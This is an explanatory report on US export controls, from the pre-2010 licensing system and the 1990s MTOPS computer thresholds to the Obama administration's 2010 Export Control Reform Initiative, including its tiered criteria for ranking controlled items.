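# US Export Controls on Advanced Chips and the 2010 Export Control Reform Initiative

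## How US export controls worked before 2010

Export controls are a government's rules on what its companies may sell abroad and to whom. In 2010, the Obama administration set out to rebuild the US system through the Export Control Reform Initiative, which aimed to guard fewer items more tightly and ease trade in the rest. In October 2022, the United States used the same body of regulations to take the opposite approach, broadly restricting sales of advanced computing chips to its rival China. Both policies built on an existing system of two control lists, a licensing procedure, agreements with allies, and nearly two decades of experience in restricting computer exports by speed.

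### Dual-use items

A dual-use item is a good, program or piece of know-how with both civilian and military uses. Computers are the standard example. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), Senator Susan Collins observed that scientists had designed the atomic bomb with slide rules and the first stealth bomber with a fairly primitive computer. She argued that the next generation of weapons would need the most advanced computers, which are also used to model the weather.

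An AI chip is dual-use in the same way. It performs huge numbers of arithmetic operations in parallel, and a company that trains a chatbot buys the same chip that a weapons laboratory would want. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the government restricts such chips because their use in supercomputing and AI aids the development of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. Since harmless and dangerous buyers want the same chip, a government that wants to control it has to go by how powerful it is, where it is going and who will use it.

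### One export, step by step

Take a US manufacturer in 2009 with an order for a very fast computer from a research institute in China.

A company first has to find out which list covers its product. The US Munitions List (USML) covers weapons and other defense articles, and the State Department administers it under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Control List (CCL) covers mainly dual-use items, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020), nearly every export of a munitions item needs a license, whoever the buyer is, and a firm that makes such items must register and pay a yearly fee even if it never exports. If the company is unsure which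 list applies, the State Department decides.

A commercial computer belongs on the CCL, so the next step is to classify it. The list has ten categories, numbered from 0 to 9, and each has five groups: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. Every entry carries an export control classification number, or ECCN. The computer falls under 4A003, where the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. (The advanced chips of the later controls sit under 3A090, in electronics.)

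The entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and the performance threshold at which controls apply. The company then checks whether the destination requires a license. The items controlled for national security come from a list that the United States shares with other countries, but the US government makes its own decisions about which destinations require a license. Exporting a computer above the threshold to China required one.

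The manufacturer next has to consider the end use and end user, because even a product that appears on no list can need a license. Nearly everything of US origin is "subject to the EAR," and BIS can require a license for an ordinary item if the buyer works on missiles or nuclear weapons. These catch-all controls date from the George H. W. Bush administration. BIS also publishes the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a license. The manufacturer has to screen its customer for all of these restrictions, though it often knows less about the customer than the government does.

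Before applying, the company checks for a license exception, a standing permission to ship without an individual license if the sale meets stated conditions. The exporter certifies that it does. In 2009 one exception allowed exports of high-performance computers to friendly countries, with no limit on computing power, but it did not cover this sale. The company therefore applies for a license and encloses a security plan signed by the Chinese institute.

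Officials now apply the license review policy, which may call for case-by-case review of the particular sale or for a presumption of denial that the applicant has to overcome. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes the timetable, which is based on a 1995 executive order. BIS has nine days to decide the case, ask for more information or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the case can go to a working-level committee, then to a panel of assistant secretaries, a board of cabinet members and the President. All the steps before the President should take no more than 90 days in total, though requests for information can pause the count.

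Several other agencies share responsibility for export controls. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and nuclear material, the Energy Department authorizes exports of nuclear technology, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice handle criminal cases. Exporters and government auditors complained for years about this division of labor, and the planners of the 2010 reform wanted to end it. If a US laboratory shows controlled technology to a foreign researcher on its own premises, the regulations treat that as an export to the researcher's country, even though nothing is shipped.

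### A temporary law that kept lapsing

Congress first gave the President power over exports of military equipment in 1940 and extended it to civilian goods in 1942. According to Fergusson and his colleagues, Congress kept this power in place after the war because demand from Europe and East Asia, both in ruins, was driving up the price of scarce American goods. The Export Control Act of 1949 added the Cold War purposes of furthering foreign policy and safeguarding national security to that of protecting the domestic economy. Congress renewed the Act with little change for almost twenty years.

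Export controls by a single country would only have shifted the trade to other suppliers, so in 1949 the United States and its main European allies formed the Coordinating Committee, known as COCOM, to restrict exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. A similar committee for China followed in 1952. COCOM members kept a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's sales.

By the late 1960s US rules had become stricter than COCOM's, and American firms were losing business to European and Japanese competitors. Congress responded in the Export Administration Act of 1969 with the concept of foreign availability, which recurs in every later dispute. If buyers can get a comparable item elsewhere in sufficient quantity, a US control loses American firms the sale and achieves nothing. The 1969 Act still let the President restrict such items, but required the administration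 to report its reasons to Congress. In 1977 Congress also declared that having a communist government should no longer be enough to determine how US export controls treated a country. The Export Administration Act of 1979 went further in the same direction, and the present EAR developed from it.

Congress repeatedly let the 1979 Act expire. Each time, the President declared a national emergency and kept the rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute meant for foreign threats. The 1979 Act lapsed in 1994, was revived for ten months from November 2000, and lapsed for the last time in August 2001. From then until the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 gave the rules a permanent statute, the everyday licensing of machine tools and computers depended on a declared emergency. When the Obama administration began its reform, it could therefore rewrite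 the regulations, but no current export control statute supported them.

### The four regimes

COCOM dissolved in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries threatened them. Four looser groups now coordinate export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose negotiations ended in July 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, so it includes most of what matters for computers and chips.

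Wassenaar had 33 members in 1998 and 40 by 2006. Its members maintain common control lists, with a stricter "sensitive" list inside the dual-use one, and report their transfers to each other twice a year. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how much weaker this arrangement is than COCOM. Each government licenses exports under its own law, and no member can veto another's sale. Members must report a refusal to sell a sensitive item within 60 days, but another member may still make the sale.

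The lists are hard to change because members must agree on changes by consensus. According to *High Performance Computers*, the Commerce Department's account of its computer controls in 1998, 31 of the 33 members wanted to lift controls on all computers below a certain speed that year, and only the United States and the United Kingdom objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* reports that the difficulty of reaching consensus has since led some policymakers to favor smaller groups of like-minded states.

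### Rationing computers by speed

Computers were especially difficult to regulate under this system because they improved so quickly. To decide which ones needed a license, the government scored each machine by its composite theoretical performance (CTP), an estimate of the most operations it could complete in a second, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An Intel 386, a desktop processor of the late 1980s, scored about 6 MTOPS and a Pentium II of 1998 about 408. Most new desktop computers of 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000.

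In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license for exports of computers above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the single threshold with four tiers of countries. Officials assigned each country to a tier based on six criteria: its weapons programs, membership in the control regimes, the quality of its own export controls, relations with the United States, any UN sanctions, and its licensing record. *Export Controls* (1998), by the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, lists the resulting assignments.

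| Computer tier, 1996 | Countries | License required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, in Western Europe, plus Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America and Southeast Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for civilian ones |
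| 4 | 7: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For practically any computer, with a presumption of denial |

The numbers came largely from *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997, while many US defense programs used machines of 7,000 MTOPS or more. So 7,000 looked like the lowest threshold the government could still enforce.

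GAO found that the Stanford team had no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed what China or Russia could do with them, although that was part of its task. The team's principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. Nobody in the executive branch made a threat assessment either, and officials could not explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study put the limit of control at twice that. GAO also found few foreign suppliers. American firms dominated the market, their Japanese and German rivals worked under similar controls, and machines above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to Tier 3 countries without restriction.

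The new policy quickly cut the number of licenses the government approved for fast computers, from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while recorded exports of these machines rose from about 300 to more than 3,300. Companies now had to judge for themselves whether a Tier 3 customer was civilian or military. Some judged wrongly, and some did not try to get it right. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute.

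GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) describes the rules Congress set in the defense authorization act that President Clinton signed in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of the reviewing agencies objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. Officials also had to visit the computers after delivery. These visits could confirm that a computer was still in the building but showed little about what it was being used for, and China allowed no visits until 1998. The President had to justify to Congress each increase in the Tier 3 notification level and describe the military uses it would allow.

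### The thresholds chase the market

The levels rose quickly anyway. The figures below, in MTOPS, show the level above which an exporter needed a license. They come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of the Commerce Department's yearly report on its controls.

| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
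| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit (merged into Tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The threshold for civilian buyers in China rose 27-fold in six years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reconstructs how officials set one of the increases, in August 2000. Manufacturers expected a new processor of 6,100 MTOPS that fall and a widely sold eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001. The administration set the threshold just above the second figure, at 28,000. The Commerce Department defended the principle of basing thresholds on expected products in its 2002 chapter, which described effective control as a level just above what risky buyers could already get elsewhere.

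That principle leaves out what the buyer could do with the machine. The President's report of August 2000 covered 22 military applications. GAO counted 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold, all of them in a study the Pentagon already had. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) and *Export Controls* (2002) made much the same complaint about the next two increases in the threshold.

The metric made the question hard for officials to answer. US laboratories had simulated nuclear blasts on machines of roughly 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS, but engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray computer rated at 958. These scores measured the machines people had used, which could be faster than the job required. For nuclear weapons, test data mattered more than speed. A 1998 Energy Department study found that fast computers would help China's program most, because China had test data to use with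 them, while a beginner could design a crude bomb on a personal computer.

The deeper problem was clustering, or linking many cheap computers to work on one problem. By 1999 people had built clusters from off-the-shelf parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the Tier 3 threshold of August 2000. GAO therefore called the system ineffective, because it controlled individual computers but not the parts used to build clusters. This is compatible with GAO's 1998 finding that foreign firms sold few fast computers to Tier 3, since buyers no longer needed a foreign supercomputer maker if they could buy ordinary American components. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had already remarked that the United States was helping to create foreign availability through its own exports. However, officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder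 to run than to build.

The Pentagon's advisers reached a similar view. The Defense Science Board (1999), a panel of outside experts, warned that much of the technology on which US forces meant to base their superiority was commercial, and that this was the technology the Pentagon was least able to deny to its rivals. A Pentagon report of February 2001, which McLoughlin and Fergusson credit to the same board, went further. According to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001), it found that by late 1999 the hardware controls "could be easily circumvented" and recommended replacing them with protection for specialized military software. President Clinton also supported ending the computer controls in his last days in office, but the 1997 law kept them in place.

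Some people still saw value in hardware controls. The Stanford researchers themselves had concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) that the controls were still viable, though much weaker than before. At the 2001 Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, protested that the threshold had gone from 2,000 to 85,000 MTOPS in a year without any serious study of the risk. (The comparison is a little unfair, because 2,000 was the level for notification and civilian buyers in Tier 3 could already get machines of 12,300 MTOPS without a license.) He added that sales to Tier 3 were under a tenth of US exports of fast computers, so industry had little to lose. Senator Robert Bennett replied that France, Japan, Germany and China itself were making comparable chips, and that a ban would push the Chinese to use their own and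 then to compete with American firms everywhere else.

The government continued to loosen controls in 2003. In January, it dropped the license requirement for general-purpose microprocessors sold to civilian buyers in China and Russia but kept it for military buyers. In December, it stopped requiring licenses for computers up to 190,000 MTOPS, except for embargoed and sanctioned countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The 2022 controls would again target components, the level at which clustering had made the earlier controls ineffective.

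### A new measure, and the tiers that stayed

A narrower control on the largest machines remained, with a better measure of their performance. On GAO's recommendation, a panel from government and industry met in 2004 to replace the old measure, CTP, and Wassenaar adopted the panel's proposal in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the change into US law that April.

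The old formula had two faults. It credited computers for short operations, simple arithmetic on small numbers that cheap processors now did in bulk for sound and video, and this could inflate a score by as much as a factor of two. It also failed to separate a pile of ordinary processors from a vector supercomputer, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once and which mattered more for weapons work. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

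APP = the sum, over all processors, of *W* × *R*

Here *R* is a processor's peak rate in trillions of such operations per second, and *W* is a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the threshold at 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A machine made of ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before a sale to China needed a license, and a vector machine only about 0.83 trillion. The two scales do not convert exactly, but the table in *License Exceptions TSR and APP Levels* lists 190,000 MTOPS beside 0.1 WT for computer technology, which suggests that the new threshold for computers was several times higher than the old one. BIS again cited foreign availability, since Chinese clusters of ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

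In 2004, experts excluded low-precision operations from the performance measure because they considered them irrelevant. AI chips mostly perform these operations, and total processing performance, the later measure for chips, counts them again.

The country ranking survived these changes. Tier 2 was eliminated in 2001, and the 2006 rule dropped the label Tier 4 because other provisions already covered those countries. Tiers 1 and 3 remained, with China in Tier 3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception APP (Section 740.7 of the EAR)*, as amended in June 2011, still uses these tiers. The Obama administration also proposed tiers in 2010, but for ranking items rather than countries.

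## The 2010 plan to merge the control system

In January 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) added the protection of critical military technology to its list of high-risk government activities. It examined eight programs, including both export licensing systems, and blamed their weaknesses on poor coordination, inefficient procedures and a failure to check whether the programs worked. The Commerce and State Departments had not settled which of them controlled certain missile technology, so exporters had to decide for themselves which rules to follow. The State Department had set up a fast track for arms exports supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but met its own deadlines for only 19 percent of the applications. The Commerce Department tracked how efficiently it processed licenses but not whether its controls were effective.

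Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave more examples in a speech on April 20, 2010, which the Pentagon published as *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010). An American company with approval to export F-16 fighters still needed separate licenses for many of the parts. Gates saw little sense in putting "every latch, wire and lug nut" through the same lengthy process as the aircraft. A British C-17 transport plane sat disabled in Australia for hours. The part it needed was available, but US law required the Australians to ask permission before making the repair.

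Gates added that the government was reviewing tens of thousands of applications for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approving well over 95 percent of them. He wanted officials to stop spending time on the easy 95 percent and concentrate on the rest. The approval rate supports his point that officials spent much of their effort on sales they were almost certain to approve. It doesn't prove that the licenses were useless, since a license requirement can also deter companies from proposing bad sales.

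Because authority was divided, a company that needed licenses from two agencies for a single order could get one approval and one refusal. The Congressional Research Service traced such conflicts to the way agencies shared applications. BIS sent its applications to the Pentagon and to several State Department bureaus, but not to the State Department office that licensed weapons, and that office didn't send its own to BIS. Gates said some exporters exploited the confusion by trying several agencies until one gave the answer they wanted. One person who had exported without a license a carbon material used in the nose cones of intercontinental missiles escaped prosecution by presenting contradictory rulings from two agencies.

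By 2011, confusion over who was in charge was a better argument for reform than slowness, because some of the delays were already shrinking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the President's Reform Initiative* (2011), the time the State Department took to decide which list covered a product fell from 112 days in 2002 to 36 days in 2010. The department took an average of 17 days to process an arms license in fiscal year 2011.

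### From the review to the speech

Pressure for an overhaul was building by 2009. In testimony to a House subcommittee that June, GAO called for a fundamental re-examination of the system. *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009), a study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, pointed out that the controls had been designed for a single enemy, the Soviet Union and its allies, and concluded that the system now harmed both national security and the economy. Gates had co-chaired the committee that produced the study until he became Secretary of Defense in December 2006, as Abramson noted in *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* (May 2010).

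President Obama announced a review of the whole system on August 13, 2009. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*, issued on the day of Gates's speech, reports that the review's task force found the system too complicated and too repetitive, and thought the government was trying to protect too much. The government issued almost 130,000 licenses in 2009 through three main agencies, none of which could see the others' decisions. A senior Pentagon official told reporters that the National Intelligence Council, which prepares assessments for the whole government, considered the system itself a potential threat to national security.

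Gates and other officials briefed congressional leaders on January 27, 2010, and met some resistance. Obama outlined the theme in a March speech, and Gates presented the plan in April. Gates admitted that few people at the Pentagon had been enthusiastic about earlier reforms, and said that senior officials would drive this one "from the top down."

### Four singles in three phases

Gates proposed four reforms, which became known as the "four singles."

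A single control list would replace the USML and the CCL, so companies would no longer have to work out which one covered a product. Officials would sort items into tiers by sensitivity and move them to lower tiers as they became less sensitive.

A single agency would license exports of both weapons and dual-use goods. In April the administration had not yet chosen where to put the agency. On June 30 General James Jones, the National Security Adviser, announced that it would be independent, with cabinet members as its board of directors. The Congressional Research Service expected it to take over licensing from BIS, the State Department's arms export office and the Treasury's sanctions office. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department would keep their nuclear licensing roles because they handled few applications from a small group of exporters.

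The enforcement agency was meant only to coordinate investigators. Customs agents, the FBI and the Commerce and State Departments would continue to enforce the rules.

Finally, a single computer system would receive and process every application and check buyers against one list of banned parties.

The administration divided the work into three phases. The table summarizes the White House fact sheet.

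| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | Harmonize definitions and write criteria for ranking items | Restructure both lists into identical tiers, drop some unilateral controls and propose changes to the multilateral regimes | Merge the two lists |
| Licensing | Simplify and standardize procedures | Apply the same policies to both lists and require fewer licenses | Create the single agency |
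| Enforcement | Create a center to coordinate investigations | Expand outreach and compliance work | Create the coordination agency |
| Computer system | Establish what the agencies need and begin work on one entry point for exporters | Move toward one electronic licensing system | Run licensing and enforcement on one system |
| What Congress had to do | Nothing | Receive notice before items left the USML, and provide more money | Pass legislation |

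Gates wanted to finish all three phases within about a year and hoped that Obama could sign a law in 2010. He called the first two phases substantial progress but insufficient by themselves. But in November 2010 Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary of commerce in charge of export licensing policy, said that the administration could make the fundamental reforms by executive action and needed Congress only to create the new structures (Wolf, 2010, *Prepared Text of Remarks of Assistant Secretary Kevin Wolf*). If so, most of the practical benefit would come from rewriting the lists, which the President could do even if the bill failed.

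### The seven principles

Wolf was speaking at a trade conference in London, where he set out seven principles that Obama had given the reformers:

1. Controls should focus on a small core of items that could seriously threaten US security. These include weapons of mass destruction, the means of delivering them and advanced conventional weapons.
2. The United States should coordinate its controls fully with the multilateral regimes. The regimes should concentrate on items that come almost entirely from their members, or that give the members a large and measurable military advantage.
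3. Controls that the United States imposes alone must serve an existing legal or foreign policy objective, such as preventing human rights abuses.
4. The lists should make clear what they cover, and officials should be able to update them easily as technology emerges, matures or spreads.
5. Regulations should be transparent, decisions predictable and prompt, and policies flexible enough to meet new threats.
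6. The government should strengthen enforcement and become better at stopping unapproved shipments.
7. Controls should take account of counterterrorism, including the need to export useful items such as airport screening machines.

The second principle is consistent with the lesson of the computer controls that the United States and its partners can effectively withhold an item when no one else makes it.

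The third principle requires the government to give a reason for acting alone, but "foreign policy objective" is a broad category and the principle sets no test of whether the control will work. Wolf also wanted the power to act quickly and alone on emerging technologies. BIS was creating temporary "holding" entries on the CCL for new items that fit no existing entry, and officials would look for unilateral controls that the regimes ought to adopt.

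The plan left the main restrictions on China in place. Wolf said the government had no plans to change its ban on exporting munitions to China or its restrictions on certain dual-use items for Chinese military use. It would also keep its sanctions on Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Syria and most of Sudan. Gates had not built his argument around China. His prepared speech never named the country, and his examples of the worst dangers were a terrorist group obtaining a component for a weapon of mass destruction and a rogue state seeking missile parts.

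### Walls, fences and yards

In April 2010 Gates called for "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items." A White House fact sheet released the same day quoted the phrase "high walls around a smaller yard" without naming a speaker. By May, as Abramson reported, people often described the approach as "higher fences around fewer items." In November Wolf described it as a "higher fence around a smaller yard" and credited the phrase to Gates, although it does not appear in Gates's April speech. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, later used nearly the same phrase for controls aimed at China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes it as a "high fence around a small yard."

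The idea predates these phrases. *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 National Academies report, examined whether the Soviet Union was gaining military strength from American university research. Its panel, led by the physicist Dale Corson, recommended leaving research in a field unrestricted unless it met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with a short path from science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military advantage. And the United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries with equally secure controls. The panel's most visible example of a sensitive field was part of microelectronics.

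Gates traced his view to 1982, when he became the CIA's deputy director for intelligence. He was responsible for tracking illegal transfers of American technology and found that the control list was too long for his staff to monitor. He recalled that they were wasting time on technologies anyone could buy at Radio Shack, an electronics chain.

Under the plan, many sensitive items would go to allies under a license exception, and Wolf used "higher fences" to mean the conditions attached to it. A company in an allied country that received an item under the exception would need a license to send it to a country outside the arrangement, and would have to tell later customers that the item was controlled. BIS might also inspect and audit more often, or require identifying marks on the goods. These conditions would mostly stop friendly buyers from passing items on, while existing prohibitions continued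 to block direct sales to hostile buyers.

### Objections and replies

Members of Congress worried mainly that looser controls would help America's enemies. Howard McKeon, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, insisted that any change bring "greater protection and monitoring" of key defense items. Anticipating this objection, Gates had argued that no system is foolproof, and that officials with fewer items to watch would be more likely to catch a dangerous export. The government would also keep its power to impose sanctions on any foreign country or group.

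His reply depends on officials knowing which items are dangerous. Early in the reform, they tested their method on the USML category for tanks and military vehicles. Of the 12,000 items in the category that the State Department had licensed the previous year, they expected about 74 percent to move to Commerce Department control. Robert Shaw, who directed the export control program at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, wrote in *WMD Nonproliferation* about a year into the reform that the figure alarmed some observers, who feared the government would release militarily important technology by mistake. Shaw thought the danger was smaller than it looked. Brake pads might leave the control lists, but a manufacturer would still need a license to sell them to a buyer under weapons-related sanctions. In December 2010, the administration also made such buyers easier to identify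 by combining several agencies' lists of restricted parties into one.

Shaw had a different complaint, about how the administration presented the reform. Jones had said that America's future security lay in its competitiveness, and other officials spoke in similar terms. Shaw thought this language obscured the goal of stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, even though the detailed proposals served that goal well. It also drew the administration into a dispute over whether export controls should promote American industry or contain China, which was sharp enough to stall legislation. He suggested that the reform would be easier to defend if it were presented as a campaign against weapons proliferation. Administration officials repeatedly promised that the changes would not weaken US commitments to the four multilateral regimes.

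Brad Sherman, who chaired the House subcommittee on nonproliferation and trade, wanted to put the proposed licensing agency in the State Department because he thought the Defense Department refused licenses too often and the Commerce Department approved them too often. WilmerHale's *Administration Unveils Proposal for Export Control Reform*, a law firm's note to clients, predicted a struggle between departments over the agency's location. Jones's plan to make it independent avoided favoring any of them. But the Congressional Research Service doubted that merging the offices would end their disagreements, since the new agency would still have to consult the State and Defense Departments. It also pointed out that a shared computer system might be enough to let agencies see one another's decisions, one of Jones's main reasons for the merger.

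WilmerHale noted that a single American list might fit badly with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps separate lists for munitions and dual-use goods. Gates had promised full compliance with existing international obligations but did not explain how a single list would correspond to Wassenaar's two.

Several congressional committees shared authority over export controls, and each could slow a bill down. Even Howard Berman, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who was relatively receptive to the reform, promised only to consider a merger carefully if the President proposed one. A congressional source told Abramson in April 2010 that legislators saw the plan as only a "study." In November, Wolf said the administration was preparing a bill to create the licensing agency and would seek action on it soon. In July 2011, the Congressional Research Service still described such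 legislation as something the administration might propose.

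## The three tiers proposed for controlled items

The administration could carry out some of its reforms without Congress, including ranking the items on the control lists. In the prepared text of his April speech, *Export-Control Reform* (2010), Gates reserved the strictest controls for the "crown jewels," especially technologies that no foreign government or company could duplicate. In December 2010 the Commerce and State Departments published criteria for sorting both lists into three tiers and gave exporters about two months to comment.

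### Military value and availability

The criteria combined how large a military or intelligence advantage an item gives the United States with who else can supply it. The definitions below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice *Commerce Control List* (December 9, 2010).

- Tier 1 covers weapons of mass destruction, unmanned systems that can deliver them, and plants or equipment specially designed to make, process or use such weapons, their delivery systems or special nuclear materials. It also covers any other item that gives the United States a critical advantage and is available almost exclusively from the United States.
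- Tier 2 covers items available almost exclusively from members of the multilateral regimes or from countries that follow the regimes' rules. The item must give a substantial advantage, or contribute substantially to another country's own work on a Tier 1 or Tier 2 item.
- Tier 3 covers items that are available more widely but still give a significant advantage, or contribute significantly to work on an item in any tier. It also takes in whatever else the United States controls for reasons of national security, foreign policy or human rights.

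An item that fits none of the tiers should not be on a control list.

BIS defined the three degrees of advantage by where the United States needs to stand relative to its rivals and by what could happen if an item were not controlled.

| Advantage | What the United States needs | Danger without a control | One of BIS's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | To stay ahead, because it cannot afford parity | A grave threat to national security | Armed hostilities against the United States or its allies |
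| Substantial | To keep at least parity | A serious threat to national security | Substantial impairment of a national security program |
| Significant | Not specified | Damage to national security that officials could reasonably expect | Impairment of a national security program |

The scale resembles the one for classified documents, which runs from damage (confidential) through serious damage (secret) to exceptionally grave damage (top secret). The examples don't separate the levels very well. The last two in the table differ by a single adjective, and BIS also listed "critical assistance" to a foreign weapons program as a grave threat, which makes the definition of "critical" partly circular.

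BIS described an item as "almost exclusively available" if only a very small number of other countries supplied it and those countries controlled it effectively. A Tier 1 item could therefore have foreign suppliers.

Leaving aside weapons of mass destruction and the clauses on contributing to other items, the criteria reduce to a simple rule. Let *v* be 1, 2 or 3 for a critical, substantial or significant advantage. Let *a* be 1 if the item comes almost only from the United States, 2 if it comes almost only from partners, and 3 if it is available more widely. Then:

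tier = the larger of *v* and *a*

An item reaches Tier 1 only by scoring 1 on both questions, though neither department published this scoring formula. BIS described Tier 3 items as more broadly available, so an item that offers only a significant advantage but is made exclusively by American firms has no obvious tier. The State Department's *Revisions to the United States Munitions List* (2010), the companion notice for weapons, avoids this problem by dropping the availability condition from Tier 3.

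Most of the grounds for putting an item in Tier 1 concern weapons of mass destruction. Shaw thought the administration's speeches obscured the goal of nonproliferation, but he found that goal at the center of the criteria. His example of a likely Tier 2 item was the pressure transducer, a sensor used in chip factories and essential to uranium enrichment plants.

### What each tier meant for an exporter

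The White House outlined the license policy in August 2010 in *President Obama Lays the Foundation for a New Export Control System*. Exporters would generally need a license to send a Tier 1 item anywhere, even to the closest allies. Many Tier 2 items could go to partners and allies without individual licenses, and Tier 3 items could go to more destinations without them. The White House's *President Obama Announces First Steps Toward Implementation*, released in December 2010, put the last point more cautiously, saying that exporters of less sensitive items would need a license for "some, but not all, destinations."

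Items exported without a license would still be subject to limits on re-export. In the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the policies for each tier were still under development. Wolf had said in November that officials were still working out which countries went with which tiers. An exporter who knew an item's tier would therefore not yet know whether a sale to India, for example, needed a license. BIS proposed a new license exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, that would settle part of this question.

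### Describing items before ranking them

The munitions list was not ready to be sorted into tiers, because many of its entries didn't describe specific items. Most categories ended with a catch-all for every part "specifically designed or modified" for a weapon on the list. In the State Department's example, a bolt modified for a military vehicle, along with all the technical data about the bolt, came under nearly the same worldwide controls as the vehicle. The White House pointed to the brake pads of the M1A1 tank, which are almost identical to those of a fire truck. Exporting the tank's pads to any country required a license, while the truck's pads could go nearly everywhere without one.

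An entry that covers both a bolt and a turret does not fit in any single tier, so officials had to turn the munitions list into a positive list, which describes items by objective measures such as horsepower, wavelength or accuracy rather than by their designers' intent. The CCL was already mostly a positive list. The State Department called this work "opening" a category. A team would replace each general description with the specific types of article the government wanted to control. It would then decide whether each type should stay on the munitions list, move to the CCL or no longer be listed, and which tier it belonged in.

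The State Department gave commenters five guidelines for writing such a list.

1. Use measures that reasonable people would read the same way. The munitions list already did this for spherical aluminum powder, which it controlled only in particles of 60 micrometers or less.
2. Avoid catch-alls for "parts" or "components," and avoid phrases such as "military application." If a part matters, name it.
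3. Put an item on both lists only if a technical measure separates the two versions. An integrated circuit that meets the description in CCL entry 3A001 would stay under Commerce control even if its maker had built it solely for a weapon, unless its resistance to radiation exceeded the level on the munitions list.
4. If the real threshold is secret, publish a lower one that is not.
5. Use the term "specially designed" only when a multilateral commitment requires it or nothing else will work.

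Identifying an item for a positive list is easier than judging how much it matters. Officials still had to decide which wavelength or armor weight separates a substantial advantage from a significant one. Wolf called this translation of subjective judgments into objective criteria the key to the effort. The resulting numbers would also need regular revision, as the MTOPS thresholds for computers had.

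### The trial on tanks

Officials first tried the method on Category VII of the munitions list, which covers tanks and other military vehicles. They expected about 74 percent of the licensed items to move to Commerce. According to the White House, about 32 percent of the total might lose their controls, which would leave roughly 42 percent on the CCL. The other 26 percent would stay on the munitions list, with 18 percent of all the items in the middle tier, 8 percent in the lowest and none in the highest. These estimates were preliminary, and in November officials were still deciding which of the items leaving the munitions list to keep on the CCL.

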